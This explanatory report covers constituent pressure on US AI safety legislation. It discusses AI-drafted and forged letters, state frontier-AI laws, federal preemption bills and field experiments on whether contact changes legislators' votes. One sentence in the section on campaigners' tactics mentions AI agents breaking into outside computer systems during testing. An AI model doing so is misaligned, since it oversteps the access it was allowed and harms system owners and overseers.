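# Constituent pressure on AI legislation and the effect of AI-written mail

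## What constituent pressure is and why AI campaigners use it

Constituent pressure means people trying to influence their own legislators by writing to, calling or visiting them. A resident of an American state can contact one member of the House of Representatives and two senators in Washington, as well as legislators in the state capital. In Britain, people usually contact their local member of Parliament. The practice is old and costs little, and organisations across the political spectrum ask their supporters to do it.

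Groups that want governments to regulate AI also ask supporters to write to legislators. They pick a bill, tell supporters how they would like a legislator to vote, and supply talking points or a finished draft. Some publish running totals of the messages sent. A chatbot can now write a polite, specific letter in seconds, and a short program can use one to generate a thousand different letters for a few dollars. It was already unclear whether such mail changes what legislators do. It is now also unclear whether an official who receives five hundred letters has learned anything about five hundred people. These questions matter in December 2026 because Congress has several AI safety bills before it and could override laws that some states already have.

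### Kinds of message

Constituent contact, in its simplest form, is a letter, email, call or visit to a legislator from someone the legislator represents. For example, a retired nurse in Albany might write three paragraphs herself asking her House member to oppose any federal bill that would override New York's AI safety law.

Suppose instead that an advocacy group emails her a link to a page with the letter already written. She types her name and address and presses send. She has sent a form letter, a message whose text the campaign supplies and the sender changes little or not at all. She has also joined a mass campaign, an organised effort to get many people to send messages on one issue, usually through an online tool. Some mass campaigns ask supporters to write in their own words rather than send a form letter.

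Or she opens a chatbot, explains what she thinks and why, mentions her years on a hospital ward, and asks for a letter. She reads the draft, changes a line and sends it. This is an AI-assisted message, meaning that AI drafted some or all of it but a real, named person chose to send it.

Finally, suppose she does nothing, and a firm working for a client takes her name and address from a list, has software write the letter, and sends it as hers. This is a forged message, meaning one sent in the name of an invented person or of a real person who did not agree to it. The definition does not require AI, since a forger could also copy the form letter.

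The email might be identical in all four cases. The cases differ in whether the nurse holds the view, how much effort she put in, and whether she agreed to send anything. Her House member's office sees only a name, an address and some text, so it cannot tell the cases apart.

Much public discussion of "AI letters" confuses two of these cases, the AI-assisted message and the forged one. The difference is whether the named sender consented, not who or what composed the sentences. A nurse who finds writing hard and gets help from a chatbot has as much right to her legislator's attention as a neighbour who writes fluently. The office may still learn less from her letter than it would have from a handwritten one ten years ago, because the letter no longer shows that she spent an evening on the subject, but nobody has lied. Some cases are less clear, such as when a person ticked a box on a website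 months ago and her name later appears under a letter she has never read. Whether she agreed depends on what the website told her, and mail about air-quality rules in Southern California has already led to a dispute over consent.

Astroturfing means making a campaign run by an organised interest look like spontaneous public opinion. Forgery is one crude way to do this, but a campaign counts as astroturfing whenever the organiser hides its role. A trade association that openly asks its members to send a form letter is not astroturfing, but a company that secretly pays for a "citizens' coalition" is, even if every person who signs is real and sincere.

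### What contact might change

People who say that letters "work" may mean any of several effects, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

Contact might change what a legislator knows. The nurse's House member may not know that anyone in the district has heard of New York's AI law, and few opinion polls cover a single district. A letter can also show how strongly a person cares about an issue, which polls tend to miss.

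Constituent pressure might change what a legislator pays attention to. Members of Congress face thousands of bills and study very few of them. A run of letters about AI could lead an office to request a briefing, raise a question at a hearing or co-sponsor a bill, without changing anyone's opinion on the merits.

Constituent pressure might also change how the legislator votes. Campaigners usually promise this effect, and it is the hardest to establish. A legislator can learn exactly what the district thinks and still vote with the party. For AI, focusing on votes may also be premature, since the main federal bills are at an early stage and need attention first.

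Comparing legislators who got a lot of mail with legislators who got little doesn't show whether the mail influenced them. Mail arrives when an issue is in the news, which is also when lobbyists, party leaders and journalists are pressing the same people. The best test is a field experiment, which randomly assigns real people or offices to a treatment in their normal setting and compares outcomes. A researcher might pick half of a state's legislators at random, arrange for constituents to phone them before a vote, and compare how the two halves voted. Because the calls are assigned at random, a difference too large to be explained by chance is evidence that the calls affected votes.

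The effect of a message also depends on who receives it. Legislators write statutes, and agencies fill in the detail through rules. US agencies do this by notice and comment: the agency publishes a proposed rule and must consider the public's written comments before finalising it. A court can strike down a rule if the agency ignored a serious argument, but it won't overturn a statute because legislators ignored their mail. An agency that receives a thousand copies of one argument therefore has only one argument to answer, while a legislator thinking about the next election may give weight to the number of copies. That number can also influence agency heads, since politicians appoint them. Forged mail therefore does different damage in legislatures and agencies. A legislator's office may take little from messages beyond how many there are, and the number is what a forger can most easily inflate.

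### The laws and bills at stake

American law on the most capable AI systems, which legislators call frontier models, has so far come from the states. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an ambitious bill called SB 1047. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the controversy over that bill was part of the reason state legislators turned toward transparency and put less weight on liability. The main result is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, according to the law firm Alston & Bird, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. As Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe the law in *Trust but Verify*, companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and public bodies can check the companies' claims. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks, according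 to the same paper.

New York's version is the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and she signed the final text on 27 March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services write rules (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The amendment brought the law closer to California's. The heavier duties now apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, the same threshold California uses, and the maximum penalty for a first violation dropped from $10 million to $1 million (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*).

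California may soon go further. A report that Newsom commissioned, published on 18 November 2026, calls for the state to have the power to order emergency shutdowns and to "cap" recursive self-improvement, the point at which AI can train a more powerful successor by itself. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says that the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has said he will work with the legislature from January to carry out the report's recommendations.

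A federal law on the same subject could override all of these state laws, which is called preemption. In 2025, Congress considered a moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate voted it down 99 to 1. President Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025. It directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to the law firm DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order cannot repeal a state law, so agencies have to win in court or Congress has to act.

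Members of Congress kept trying to override state AI laws in 2026. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). After heavy criticism they wrote a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte's office announced on 23 July in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The newsletter Policy Gradients explained that the bill would still have overridden new state rules on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure for frontier models, but would have mostly left states in charge of how people deploy and use AI. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would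 let the federal government block unsafe models and would also override state AI laws, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

By early December the leading proposals were quite different. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious frontier bills. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place. None had become law as of 4 December.

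| Bill | Sponsors and stage | Who would test models | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Reps. Jacobs (D), Maloy (R) and Beyer (D); discussion draft of 2 December | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding safety standards, liability for developers, possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Schiff (D); introduced | Independent verification organisations | Developers need approval before they release an advanced model |
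| FRONTIER Act, revised | Rep. Trahan (D); new version outlined in November | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three bills with a Republican sponsor. Sara Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), and Celeste Maloy said it would leave Utah and other states room for safeguards of their own. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months, a delay that Hashim and colleagues regard as its biggest problem. All three bills will lapse if they haven't passed when the present Congress ends in early January 2027. The sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce them, so letters written about them this month are in practice addressed to the next Congress.

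### Why campaigners choose this tactic

On 16 September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation joined the Future of Life Institute, Consumer Reports, Common Cause and others in a letter to the Senate (ARI, 2026). They asked for mandatory standards set by government, compulsory independent audits of AI models, and federal minimum standards that states could exceed. The letter is ordinary lobbying by organisations, and the same groups use constituent contact to try to show that voters support these requests.

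Campaigners have some reason to think legislators are open to constituent pressure. Positions on AI do not yet follow party lines closely, and legislators without a settled position have more room to listen. The House bills of the summer had sponsors from both parties. In September, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, but Republican-governed Florida sought to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Campaigners also face organised opposition from groups such as the technology trade group CCIA, which was still arguing for a single national rulebook at the end of November (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). A trade group can pay for lobbyists all year round, but it cannot easily supply voters from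 a legislator's own district.

Preemption suits the tactic especially well because it is a yes-or-no question. A constituent can write "Do not override our state's law" in one sentence, and a staff member can record it as a position for or against. Mail is much less useful for choosing between the bills in the table. Whether government evaluators or independent organisations should test models is an important disagreement, but a legislator is unlikely to settle it by counting emails, most of which will read simply as support for regulating AI.

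Campaigners can point out that the main bills in Congress have moved toward their position on preemption. In June the leading House draft would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years, but in December none of the three main bills would displace a stronger state law. Hashim and colleagues call this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". Supporters of state laws wrote to Congress during those months, but any of several other events could have changed legislators' positions without the letters. AI agents broke into outside computer systems during testing, whistleblowers came forward, an Anthropic researcher's public resignation went viral, and the country held midterm elections.

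## Does contact from constituents change how legislators vote?

Daniel Bergan, who studies political communication at Michigan State University, has run two field experiments on constituent contact, using real campaigns and bills. Both times, the legislators who heard from constituents were more likely to vote the way the constituents asked. These experiments are the best evidence that contact changes votes, but both were small, and each covered one issue in one state legislature.

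### Emails in New Hampshire

Bergan ran an experiment during a campaign for smoke-free workplaces by a coalition called Clean Air Works for New Hampshire. The coalition's email software made this easy because it let organisers direct supporters to particular legislators. According to Magee (2020), in *Experiments in Advocacy*, Bergan randomly assigned 120 state legislators to receive emails from supporters or to a control group, then tracked two pivotal votes. Legislators in the first group received about three emails each. Bergan published the results in 2009. Bergan (2023), in *Ask the expert*, estimates that the emails increased support by 20 percentage points, so about two in every ten legislators emailed voted for the smoke-free bills when they otherwise would not have.

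New Hampshire is an extreme case, which helps explain how three emails could have this effect. Its House has 400 members, and the state then had about 1.3 million people, so each member represented a little over 3,000 residents. Members earn $100 a year and have no personal staff. On most bills a member probably hears from nobody, so three emails from constituents may be the only evidence of local opinion. In proportion to population, three emails to a New Hampshire representative are equivalent to about 700 to a member of the US House.

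The 20-point estimate is imprecise. If Bergan put 60 legislators in each group and about half of all members favoured the bills, chance alone would often leave the two groups 9 points apart. A raw difference would have to exceed about 18 points to pass the usual test of statistical significance. A 20-point difference would barely pass, and the true effect could be anywhere from about 2 points to nearly 40. Tracking two votes instead of one helps only a little, because the same legislators cast both.

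Researchers can narrow that range with statistical controls, which adjust for things that already predict a legislator's vote, such as party. In a sample this small, the adjustments can also change the estimate. If random assignment put five more legislators who would have supported the bill anyway among the 60 who got emails than among the 60 who didn't, the raw difference would be 8 points too large, and the controls would have to correct for that. The result depends partly on whether the researcher picked the right controls. Bergan's 2023 account reports the 20-point effect without a margin of error or an unadjusted figure, so the experiment is better evidence that the emails helped than of how much they helped.

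Small studies also tend to overestimate real effects. If the emails truly raised support by 8 points, a raw comparison with this sample size would be statistically significant only if chance pushed the estimate to 18 points or more. An estimate of 8 points would have made a weaker paper, which might not have been published.

### Phone calls in Michigan

Bergan and his colleague Richard Cole ran the second experiment in 2011 and published it in 2015. The School-Community Health Alliance of Michigan was campaigning for Matt's Safe School Law, a bill to make public schools adopt anti-bullying policies. The researchers randomly assigned each of the legislature's 148 members to a control group or to a group meant to receive 22, 33 or 65 phone calls. Over two weeks, a consulting firm called constituents of the members outside the control group, described the bill, and asked whether they would tell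 their legislator to support it. If they agreed, the firm connected them immediately.

Members in the groups that got calls were 11 to 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill. Before assigning the calls, the researchers balanced the groups by party, chamber, committee membership, sponsorship of the bill and past votes on bullying, among other things, which left less for statistical controls to correct. The true effect could still be anywhere from a few points to more than 20. Without the balancing, a comparison of groups this size would have a margin of error of roughly 12 to 19 points, depending on how the researchers split the members and how lopsided the vote was.

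More calls made no detectable difference. Bergan's explanation is that state legislators seldom hear from constituents except on very prominent issues, so even a handful of calls may be enough. That is plausible, but the experiment was a weak test of it. If each of the four groups had about 37 members, the effects of 22 and 65 calls would have had to differ by around 20 points for the researchers to distinguish the difference from chance. So 65 calls may well be somewhat more effective than 22.

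Bergan and Cole also found no evidence that the calls worked better on some kinds of legislators than others. They checked ten characteristics, including party, gender and how close the member's last election had been. Only party seemed to matter, and that result disappeared once they corrected for having run ten tests.

The callers in Michigan had not planned to contact their legislators. A firm rang them at home, read them a script about a teenager who had killed himself after high school students assaulted him, and put them through at no charge. Their calls took little more effort than a form letter, but still seem to have influenced how legislators voted. The firm had no cheap way to supply the callers, because each had to be a real constituent who agreed to speak.

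Bergan expected phone calls to work better than emails, citing polls in which legislators said they paid more attention to calls and visits. This was in the conclusion of the New Hampshire paper, reprinted in Better Democracy NZ's *Does Grassroots Lobbying Work?* (2009). The later Michigan estimate for calls was lower than the New Hampshire estimate for emails. But the studies covered different states and bills, and their margins of error were wide, so the two estimates don't show which method is better.

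### Legislators who learned what their district thought

A legislator who gets a phone call from a constituent learns what that person wants and has reason to think the caller may remember the vote at the next election. Butler and Nickerson (2011), in *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, tested the effect of the information without the pressure. They surveyed 10,690 New Mexicans about the governor's spending proposals for a special legislative session in the summer of 2008, including a one-off tax rebate. They then gave a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote in line with their constituents.

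This experiment involved no contact from constituents, but it is evidence that some legislators want to follow local opinion and don't know what it is, which is one reason a letter might work. However, letters come only from people who were willing to write or whom a campaign persuaded, while a good survey also reaches people who don't care much. If 60 per cent of a district favours a bill but opponents send most of the mail, a survey would move a responsive legislator toward the majority, and the mail could move them away from it.

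The New Mexico experiment was also small, and it may have underestimated the effect. Legislators talk to each other, so some in the control group may have learned the survey results from colleagues. In 2014 Alexander Coppock reanalysed the data and concluded that the total effect was nearly twice the original estimate. Other researchers could not reproduce this result. Coppock (2016), in the correction to *Information Spillovers*, traced the problem to a coding error and said the experiment was too small to detect such spillovers. Spillovers could also have occurred in New Hampshire and Michigan, where legislators who got messages sat in the same chambers as those who didn't.

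*Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials* (Kalla and Porter, 2020) reports a discouraging result from a much larger project, which offered 2,346 state legislators free access to estimates of opinion in their own districts. *Understanding and Reducing Bias among Political and Social Elites* (Kalla, 2018) describes the first of the project's two rounds in detail. The researchers built a website called District Pulse with polling on eight issues, including abortion, gun background checks and the minimum wage, and invited legislators three times by email and once by phone. Each legislator could see results for four of the issues, chosen at random. Some saw figures for their own district, while others saw only figures for their region of the country, as a placebo.

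Kalla and Porter invited legislators to log in and see how much of their district supported various policies. Only 11 per cent logged in, and in the second round only 2.3 per cent did. In a survey that began two weeks after the last invitation, legislators estimated their district's support for each policy. Those who had seen their own district's figures were off by 18 points on average, the same as those who had seen no figures.

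This result also has limits. About 260 legislators logged in during the first round, and fewer than 60 of them (22 per cent) answered the follow-up survey. The study could reliably detect only improvements in accuracy of about 40 per cent or more. Kalla and Porter also asked legislators how they would vote rather than observing real votes.

The two polling experiments resemble different kinds of letters. The New Mexico legislators received figures on a little-known budget question that they were about to vote on. District Pulse wasn't tied to any coming vote, and it covered famous national issues on which most politicians had fixed positions. A letter about a specific bill, sent shortly before the vote, is therefore more like the New Mexico survey, while a letter about abortion sent when no vote is near is more like District Pulse. Access also differs, because District Pulse required a password,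 whereas someone in the office has to open a letter.

Fear of losing the next election may influence legislators' votes less than campaigners assume. Matsusaka (2025) compared legislators' votes on particular laws with their constituents' votes on the same laws in state referendums. The evidence generally fitted the idea that voters elect people who already agree with them, and gave little support to theories that legislators follow their district to win re-election. If that is right, a letter is most likely to change a vote when it tells a sympathetic legislator something new, and a threat to vote for the other candidate adds less than the writer hopes. The study is observational and covers only laws that reached a referendum.

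### Lobbyists who changed nothing

Effects of 12 or 20 points look surprisingly large compared with other evidence. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four experiments conducted with three lobbyists in two state legislatures between 2016 and 2018. The lobbyists did not detectably change legislators' public positions in any of the experiments.

One of the lobbyists was close to being an ordinary constituent. He was a disabled veteran who had once interned in a Southern state's legislature and still campaigned there on veterans' issues. Camp and colleagues assigned him 24 legislators, and he met 22 of them, briefing each in person on four bills. Legislators in his group cosponsored 13.5 per cent of those bills, compared with 16.3 per cent in the control group. After adjusting for which bills came up, the researchers estimated his effect at minus 1.2 percentage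 points, give or take about 4.

The other three experiments took place in a Northern state, and each covered around 200 legislators. Lobbyists for colleges emailed legislators about student aid or building grants and asked them to tweet their support, but hardly any did. In the first two experiments, the lobbyists emailed every legislator but sent a research report only to the treatment group, so the comparison tested the effect of the report, not the request. In the last experiment, they emailed only the treatment group, about half of the legislators, and no legislator in either group tweeted.

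Camp and colleagues compare the veteran with a legislative staffer who gave the same briefings to other members of the Southern legislature. Those members cosponsored 26.7 per cent of the bills, and the researchers conclude that legislators trust staff more than outside advocates. The contrast is weaker than it looks because the staffer had, by chance, more of the popular bills. The adjusted estimate of his effect is 4 points, plus or minus about 6. The conclusion may still be right, since an earlier experiment with the same staffer found a clear effect.

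None of this directly tests constituent pressure, because the lobbyists offered policy expertise and did not claim to speak for voters in the legislator's district. Nobody measured a floor vote. Camp and colleagues also mention a 2020 experiment by A. Yan that compared the two kinds of message. A phone call from an interest group's employee did not make state legislators more likely to support the group's bill, but Yan found some evidence that calls from constituents did.

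Jeff Smith, a former Missouri state senator, reached a similar conclusion in *Constituent pressure may be more effective than lobbying* (2015). He found that campaign contributions had no statistically significant effect on policy outcomes, while constituent contacts seemed to have a substantial one. But the contacts weren't randomly assigned, so he can't separate their effect from that of whatever prompted them.

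Political scientists have proposed many influences on legislators, including party leaders, lobbyists, the press and constituents. Camp and colleagues argue that these can't all have large, consistent and independent effects on the same vote, so legislators must ignore most appeals most of the time, including phone calls from constituents. This argument applies to Bergan's results as much as to their own. Michigan's anti-bullying bill may have been an exception, but there have been too few experiments to know how common exceptions are.

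### Getting people to write is a separate problem

A campaign that relies on constituents must first persuade them to write to their legislators. The largest experiment on this took place in Britain in July 2019. The People's Vote campaign, which wanted a second referendum on leaving the European Union, had 119,362 supporters on its email list whose MPs had not backed one. It emailed a randomly chosen four-fifths of them, asking them to use its "Write to your MP" tool. Turnbull-Dugarte, Townsley and colleagues report in *Mobilising support when the stakes are high* that 3.4 per cent of those emailed wrote, compared with 0.1 per cent of the rest. The emails produced 3,344 extra messages to 346 MPs, or about ten each.

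The campaign tried four versions of the email. Some told supporters that their MP disagreed with them, and some stressed that time was short. On average neither addition helped, although past donors wrote more often when they learned that their MP disagreed with them. Baron, Foos and colleagues (2021) concluded in *How non-partisan campaigns can rally the troops* that sending the email mattered more than its content. They also checked Britain's most popular website for writing to MPs and found no sign that the campaign had merely diverted people who would have written anyway.

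The experiment did not measure how MPs responded to the messages. The campaign randomly assigned supporters, not MPs, so there is no comparable group of MPs whose constituents it left alone. The House of Commons had rejected a second referendum by 27 votes in March 2019 and by 12 in April, so a few MPs changing their votes would have mattered. Britain left the EU in January 2020 without a second referendum. The emails may have persuaded some MPs but too few to change the outcome, or they may have persuaded none.

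More recent work has also focused on the people who write. In online experiments with 25,000 Americans, Page and Ruebeck (2023), in *Reaching across the aisle*, showed some participants an invitation from a Democrat who had emailed Congress about climate change. The invitation raised the share of liberals who emailed Congress by 5.8 percentage points and of conservatives by 2.1 points. Like Turnbull-Dugarte and colleagues, Page and Ruebeck cite Bergan's two experiments as evidence that such messages affect legislators, but they did not test this themselves. No published experiment since 2023 appears to have randomly assigned constituent contact to legislators and recorded their votes.

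### From a state legislature to Congress

All these experiments studied votes in state legislatures. One field experiment involved Congress, but it measured access rather than votes. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman worked with an advocacy group that asked 191 congressional offices for meetings, randomly describing the attendees as either local constituents or local campaign donors. According to Magee, senior officials made themselves available three to four times more often when the request mentioned donors. Being a constituent helps a person less in Congress than the New Hampshire result might suggest.

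The most obvious difference between the Michigan House and Congress is the volume of messages from constituents. A Michigan House member represented about 90,000 people in 2011, and a member of the US House now represents about 760,000. Congressional offices were already getting 1,000 to 1,500 messages a week in 2013. If 22 calls worked in Michigan because few people called about legislation, 22 calls to a congressional office should have much less effect. Surveys of congressional staff suggest that offices do consider mail from constituents, but staff members' accounts of how their offices treat mail are weaker evidence than legislators' votes.

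Large districts are a problem in some state legislatures as well as in Congress. A California state senator has professional staff and represents nearly a million people, more than a US House member. A New York Assembly member represents about 135,000. California and New York have passed the most important AI safety laws so far, and California's Senate is closer to Congress than to New Hampshire's legislature in district size and staffing, which probably explain why three emails mattered in New Hampshire.

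Party discipline also limits the effect of letters. Bergan notes that the parties had no clearly defined positions on Michigan's anti-bullying bill, though some Republicans opposed it. In Congress, party leaders decide which bills reach the floor and often combine many subjects into one bill. A member who dislikes overriding state AI laws may have to accept it to pass a budget. The Senate's 99 to 1 vote in 2025 was unusual because senators could vote on the moratorium by itself. AI has so far divided the parties less than most issues, which helps campaigners, but this could change quickly.

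Legislators may think less of constituents who write to disagree with them, even if the contact does change how they vote. Daniel Butler and Adam Dynes asked state and local politicians to judge a hypothetical letter that either agreed or disagreed with them on a controversial policy, and the politicians rated the writers who disagreed as less knowledgeable. Bergan and two colleagues got a similar result with local officials and emails about the minimum wage. Officials gave writers more credit for understanding the issue when they cited a study. None of these officials was casting a vote, so the results suggest how a legislator might dismiss a letter but don't show how often that happens.

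The effect should also be weaker on more prominent issues, because a legislator who has thought about a question for months learns little from another letter. Bergan also presumes that the effects would be smaller on more publicised and polarising issues. AI is now a prominent subject, but many of the specific decisions about it get little attention. A member may have a firm public opinion about chatbots and children but none on whether a frontier AI bill should require independent audits, and a letter on audits could still be the first the office has seen.

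The alliance in Michigan faced some opposition, including from at least one conservative Christian group, but there was little other campaigning on the bill. Nobody has tested what happens when two organised campaigns contact the same legislators. If Bergan is right that the first few calls have most of the effect, the side that starts earlier might gain a temporary advantage, and extra calls might achieve very little once both sides have called. Opponents of AI regulation could also pay a consulting firm to connect callers, as the Michigan campaign did.

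### Where contact is most likely to matter

Contact from constituents is most likely to change the vote of a state legislator who has a small district and has not taken a position, when few people have heard of the bill and the vote is within two weeks. It also helps if the constituents are real and no one is organising calls on the other side. Both of Bergan's experiments came close to meeting these conditions. The effect should be smaller when any of them is not met, but nobody has measured by how much.

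Contact can change the result only if the vote is also close. Suppose calls raise each undecided member's chance of voting yes by 12 percentage points, and a campaign reaches 50 such members. The campaign should expect about six extra votes, which would be enough to pass a bill that was going to lose by five votes but not one that was going to lose by thirty. Campaigners can often tell which is more likely before they ask anyone to call.

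Contact may have more effect earlier, when a legislator is deciding whether to sponsor a bill or ask for a hearing. Camp and colleagues suggest this about lobbying, since their own experiments came after the bills had largely taken shape. The same is a reasonable guess for constituent contact, and it matters for the federal AI bills, which are far from a final vote. But Bergan counted votes on bills that had already reached the floor, so his experiments don't measure the effect of earlier contact.

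The evidence is a little more helpful on how to distribute messages. In Michigan, going from no calls to 22 made a visible difference, but going from 22 to 65 did not. A campaign with 200 volunteers across a state would therefore probably do better to have four constituents contact each of 50 undecided legislators than to have all 200 contact one committee chair, unless the chair alone can kill the bill.

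## How congressional staff sort and discount messages

In Congress, interns and junior aides handle a constituent's email, and the member may hear of it only as part of a weekly count, or not at all. A New Hampshire state representative, by contrast, has no personal staff and has to read the mail alone.

Americans send Congress more than 81 million communications a year, Noveck told a House subcommittee in *The Future of Constituent Engagement with Congress* (2025). The figure covers emails, calls, tour requests and pleas for help as well as opinions on bills. That averages about 150,000 a year for each member, or nearly 3,000 a week, though senators generally get more and House members fewer. An older count found over 200 million in 2004, but the two counts probably used different methods, so they don't show that mail has fallen by more than half. A House member can employ at most 18 permanent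 full-time staff, split between Washington and the district.

Noveck's total does not separate form letters from other messages. Staff have estimated that form emails make up at least two thirds of incoming messages, and the true share could be as high as 90 per cent. These estimates predate the 81 million figure and rest on staff members' impressions.

### One email's path through a House office

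Suppose the retired nurse in Albany writes to her House member in her own words, asking them to vote against any bill that would override New York's AI safety law. The office first checks where she lives. For *Conducting the Heavenly Chorus*, Henderson, Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues (2021) interviewed senior congressional staff and found that many offices use the contact details on a message to screen out people from other districts. This screens out some well-informed mail, such as a letter from an AI auditor in Ohio. A correct Albany address also doesn't show that the person who lives there wrote the email.

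The email then enters a database of constituents and their messages. Software logs emails automatically, but staff have to type in phone calls and social media messages themselves, and some offices skip this. The best figures come from Abernathy's *Managing constituent correspondence*, which draws on a survey and interviews of staff in 107 House offices in 2013 and 2014. It found that 95 per cent of the offices recorded every letter and email, 79 per cent recorded phone calls, and only 9 per cent recorded Facebook messages. Legislators say they pay more attention to calls than to emails, but about a fifth of these offices did not record calls in the database.

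An intern, a staff assistant or a legislative correspondent (a junior aide who drafts replies) labels the message. Abernathy found that 89 per cent of offices tagged the issue, but only 65 per cent noted which side the writer took. The note can be as short as "Pro/Con" and a bill number, according to LegBranch's *Staff perspectives on the state of constituent correspondence in the U.S. Congress*, a survey of staff in 26 offices. The label omits the nurse's reasons and her years on a hospital ward. If her member's office tags only the issue, her message will look the same in the database as a neighbour's letter asking Congress to override the state law.

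When enough people write about the same subject, staff sort the messages into a "batch" and send everyone in it the same reply. A legislative correspondent or legislative assistant usually writes the reply, and more senior staff approve new replies before they go out. The reply states the member's position and perhaps what the member has done about the issue. Staff therefore need to know which reply fits a message, and have little reason to record anything unusual in the message. If the nurse asked who would investigate an accident at an AI company once Congress had overridden New York's law, she may get a reply about the importance of American innovation that doesn't answer her question.

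Finally, most offices circulate a mail report, usually weekly. In Abernathy's survey, 71 per cent of offices included the total volume of mail. About half listed only the issues that drew the most messages, a third listed every issue, and 17 per cent listed none. Only nine offices said they gave the number of constituents for and against. In the mid-2010s, about half of House offices gave the report to the member, and about three quarters gave it to the chief of staff. If forty people write about AI in a week when two thousand write about health care and immigration, AI may not appear in a report on the top five issues. The nurse's reasons are more likely to appear in the quarter or so of offices that copy some constituents' own words into the report, sometimes because a letter is unusual or interesting.

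### Counting mail before a vote

Staff can also search the database when a vote is coming. Geoffrey Henderson and his colleagues give the fullest account of how they do it. They interviewed 18 senior staff, including 13 chiefs of staff, between August and October 2017. Of the 18, 11 worked for Democrats and seven for Republicans, and 15 worked in the House. The researchers also drew on a 2016 survey of 101 senior staff.

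One chief of staff described how his office counted mail in 2017, when Republicans were trying to repeal the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health care law. Staff sorted people into three groups: those who wanted to keep the law, those who opposed the repeal bill because it didn't go far enough, and those who supported the bill. They concluded that most constituents who contacted them opposed the bill. A simple count for and against would have grouped people who loved the law with people who wanted to abolish more of it. The interviewees are anonymous, so outsiders can't check how that member voted.

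Other interviewees said that offices often count mail before a vote or a speech. This seems to conflict with Abernathy's survey, in which only nine offices reported numbers for and against. Staff probably make these counts when they need them and leave them out of the weekly report. But about a third of the offices in the survey didn't record constituents' positions, so they couldn't count them later.

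The number of messages also matters less when the member's party has already taken a position. One chief of staff called the vast majority of votes "no-brainers". Henderson and colleagues found that mail could still affect which bills a member co-sponsors, which issues the office spends time on, and how the member votes on bills that divide the parties internally. Mail about AI legislation could currently have all three effects.

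### Asking organised groups instead

Offices rarely use polls to find out what constituents think about policy. One chief of staff said his office would like to run them but couldn't afford to. Cost can't be the whole explanation, since most state legislators ignored the free polling that Kalla and Porter offered them.

Constituents don't write about most issues, so staff contact people they expect a bill to affect and ask for their views. Henderson and colleagues call this "provoked petitioning". For an education bill, an aide might call teachers' unions, school administrators and the state government. A legislative director said that on quiet issues "we want to hear from somebody". Staff tend to call groups they already know and trust, so a group with a long-standing relationship can influence a bill before the public has heard of it.

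A single letter can lead to a bill. One legislative director recalled a constituent who wrote to complain about a change in federal law. An aide called around and found that people across the country disliked the change, and the member introduced a bill to undo it. The letter worked, without any count of letters, because it alerted the office to a problem that staff then researched themselves.

Few constituents will write about how often an AI developer should commission an audit. An office working on that question will probably call companies, trade groups, universities and any advocacy groups it knows. A mass campaign might persuade the office that AI deserves attention, but the organisations it calls have more say over the details.

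### What staff say influences them

The Congressional Management Foundation, a nonprofit that advises congressional offices, has surveyed staff about constituent contact for years. *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes, 2018) reports that over 90 per cent of staff in these surveys said contact from constituents would be important in deciding an office's position. In 2011 the vast majority said that visits, mail, questions at town halls and contact from someone who represents other constituents had at least some influence on an undecided member. However, "at least some" includes slight influence, and many members have already made up their minds.

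Staff also have reasons to exaggerate, since an aide to an elected politician is unlikely to tell a researcher that the office ignores its voters. In a 2016 survey by Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues, over 80 per cent of senior staff called constituents' opinions or messages very or extremely important. To check for exaggeration, the researchers also asked which arguments other offices used to win support, assuming those offices would choose arguments that worked. The two sets of answers broadly agreed, but both came from the same staff.

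The researchers asked staff to estimate local support for five policies and compared the answers with estimates from large opinion surveys. About 91 per cent of staff underestimated support for background checks on gun sales, and 78 per cent underestimated support for limits on carbon dioxide, so the mail had not given them an accurate picture of what their constituents wanted.

That doesn't show that they ignored it, because they may have paid close attention to an unusual group of people. In a 2025 survey of 1,001 adults, 22 per cent said they had contacted their member of Congress in the past year. *The Future of Constituent Engagement* (Neblo, 2025) puts the true figure at about one in seven, because people overstate their civic activity. Graduates are more likely than others to contact their member.

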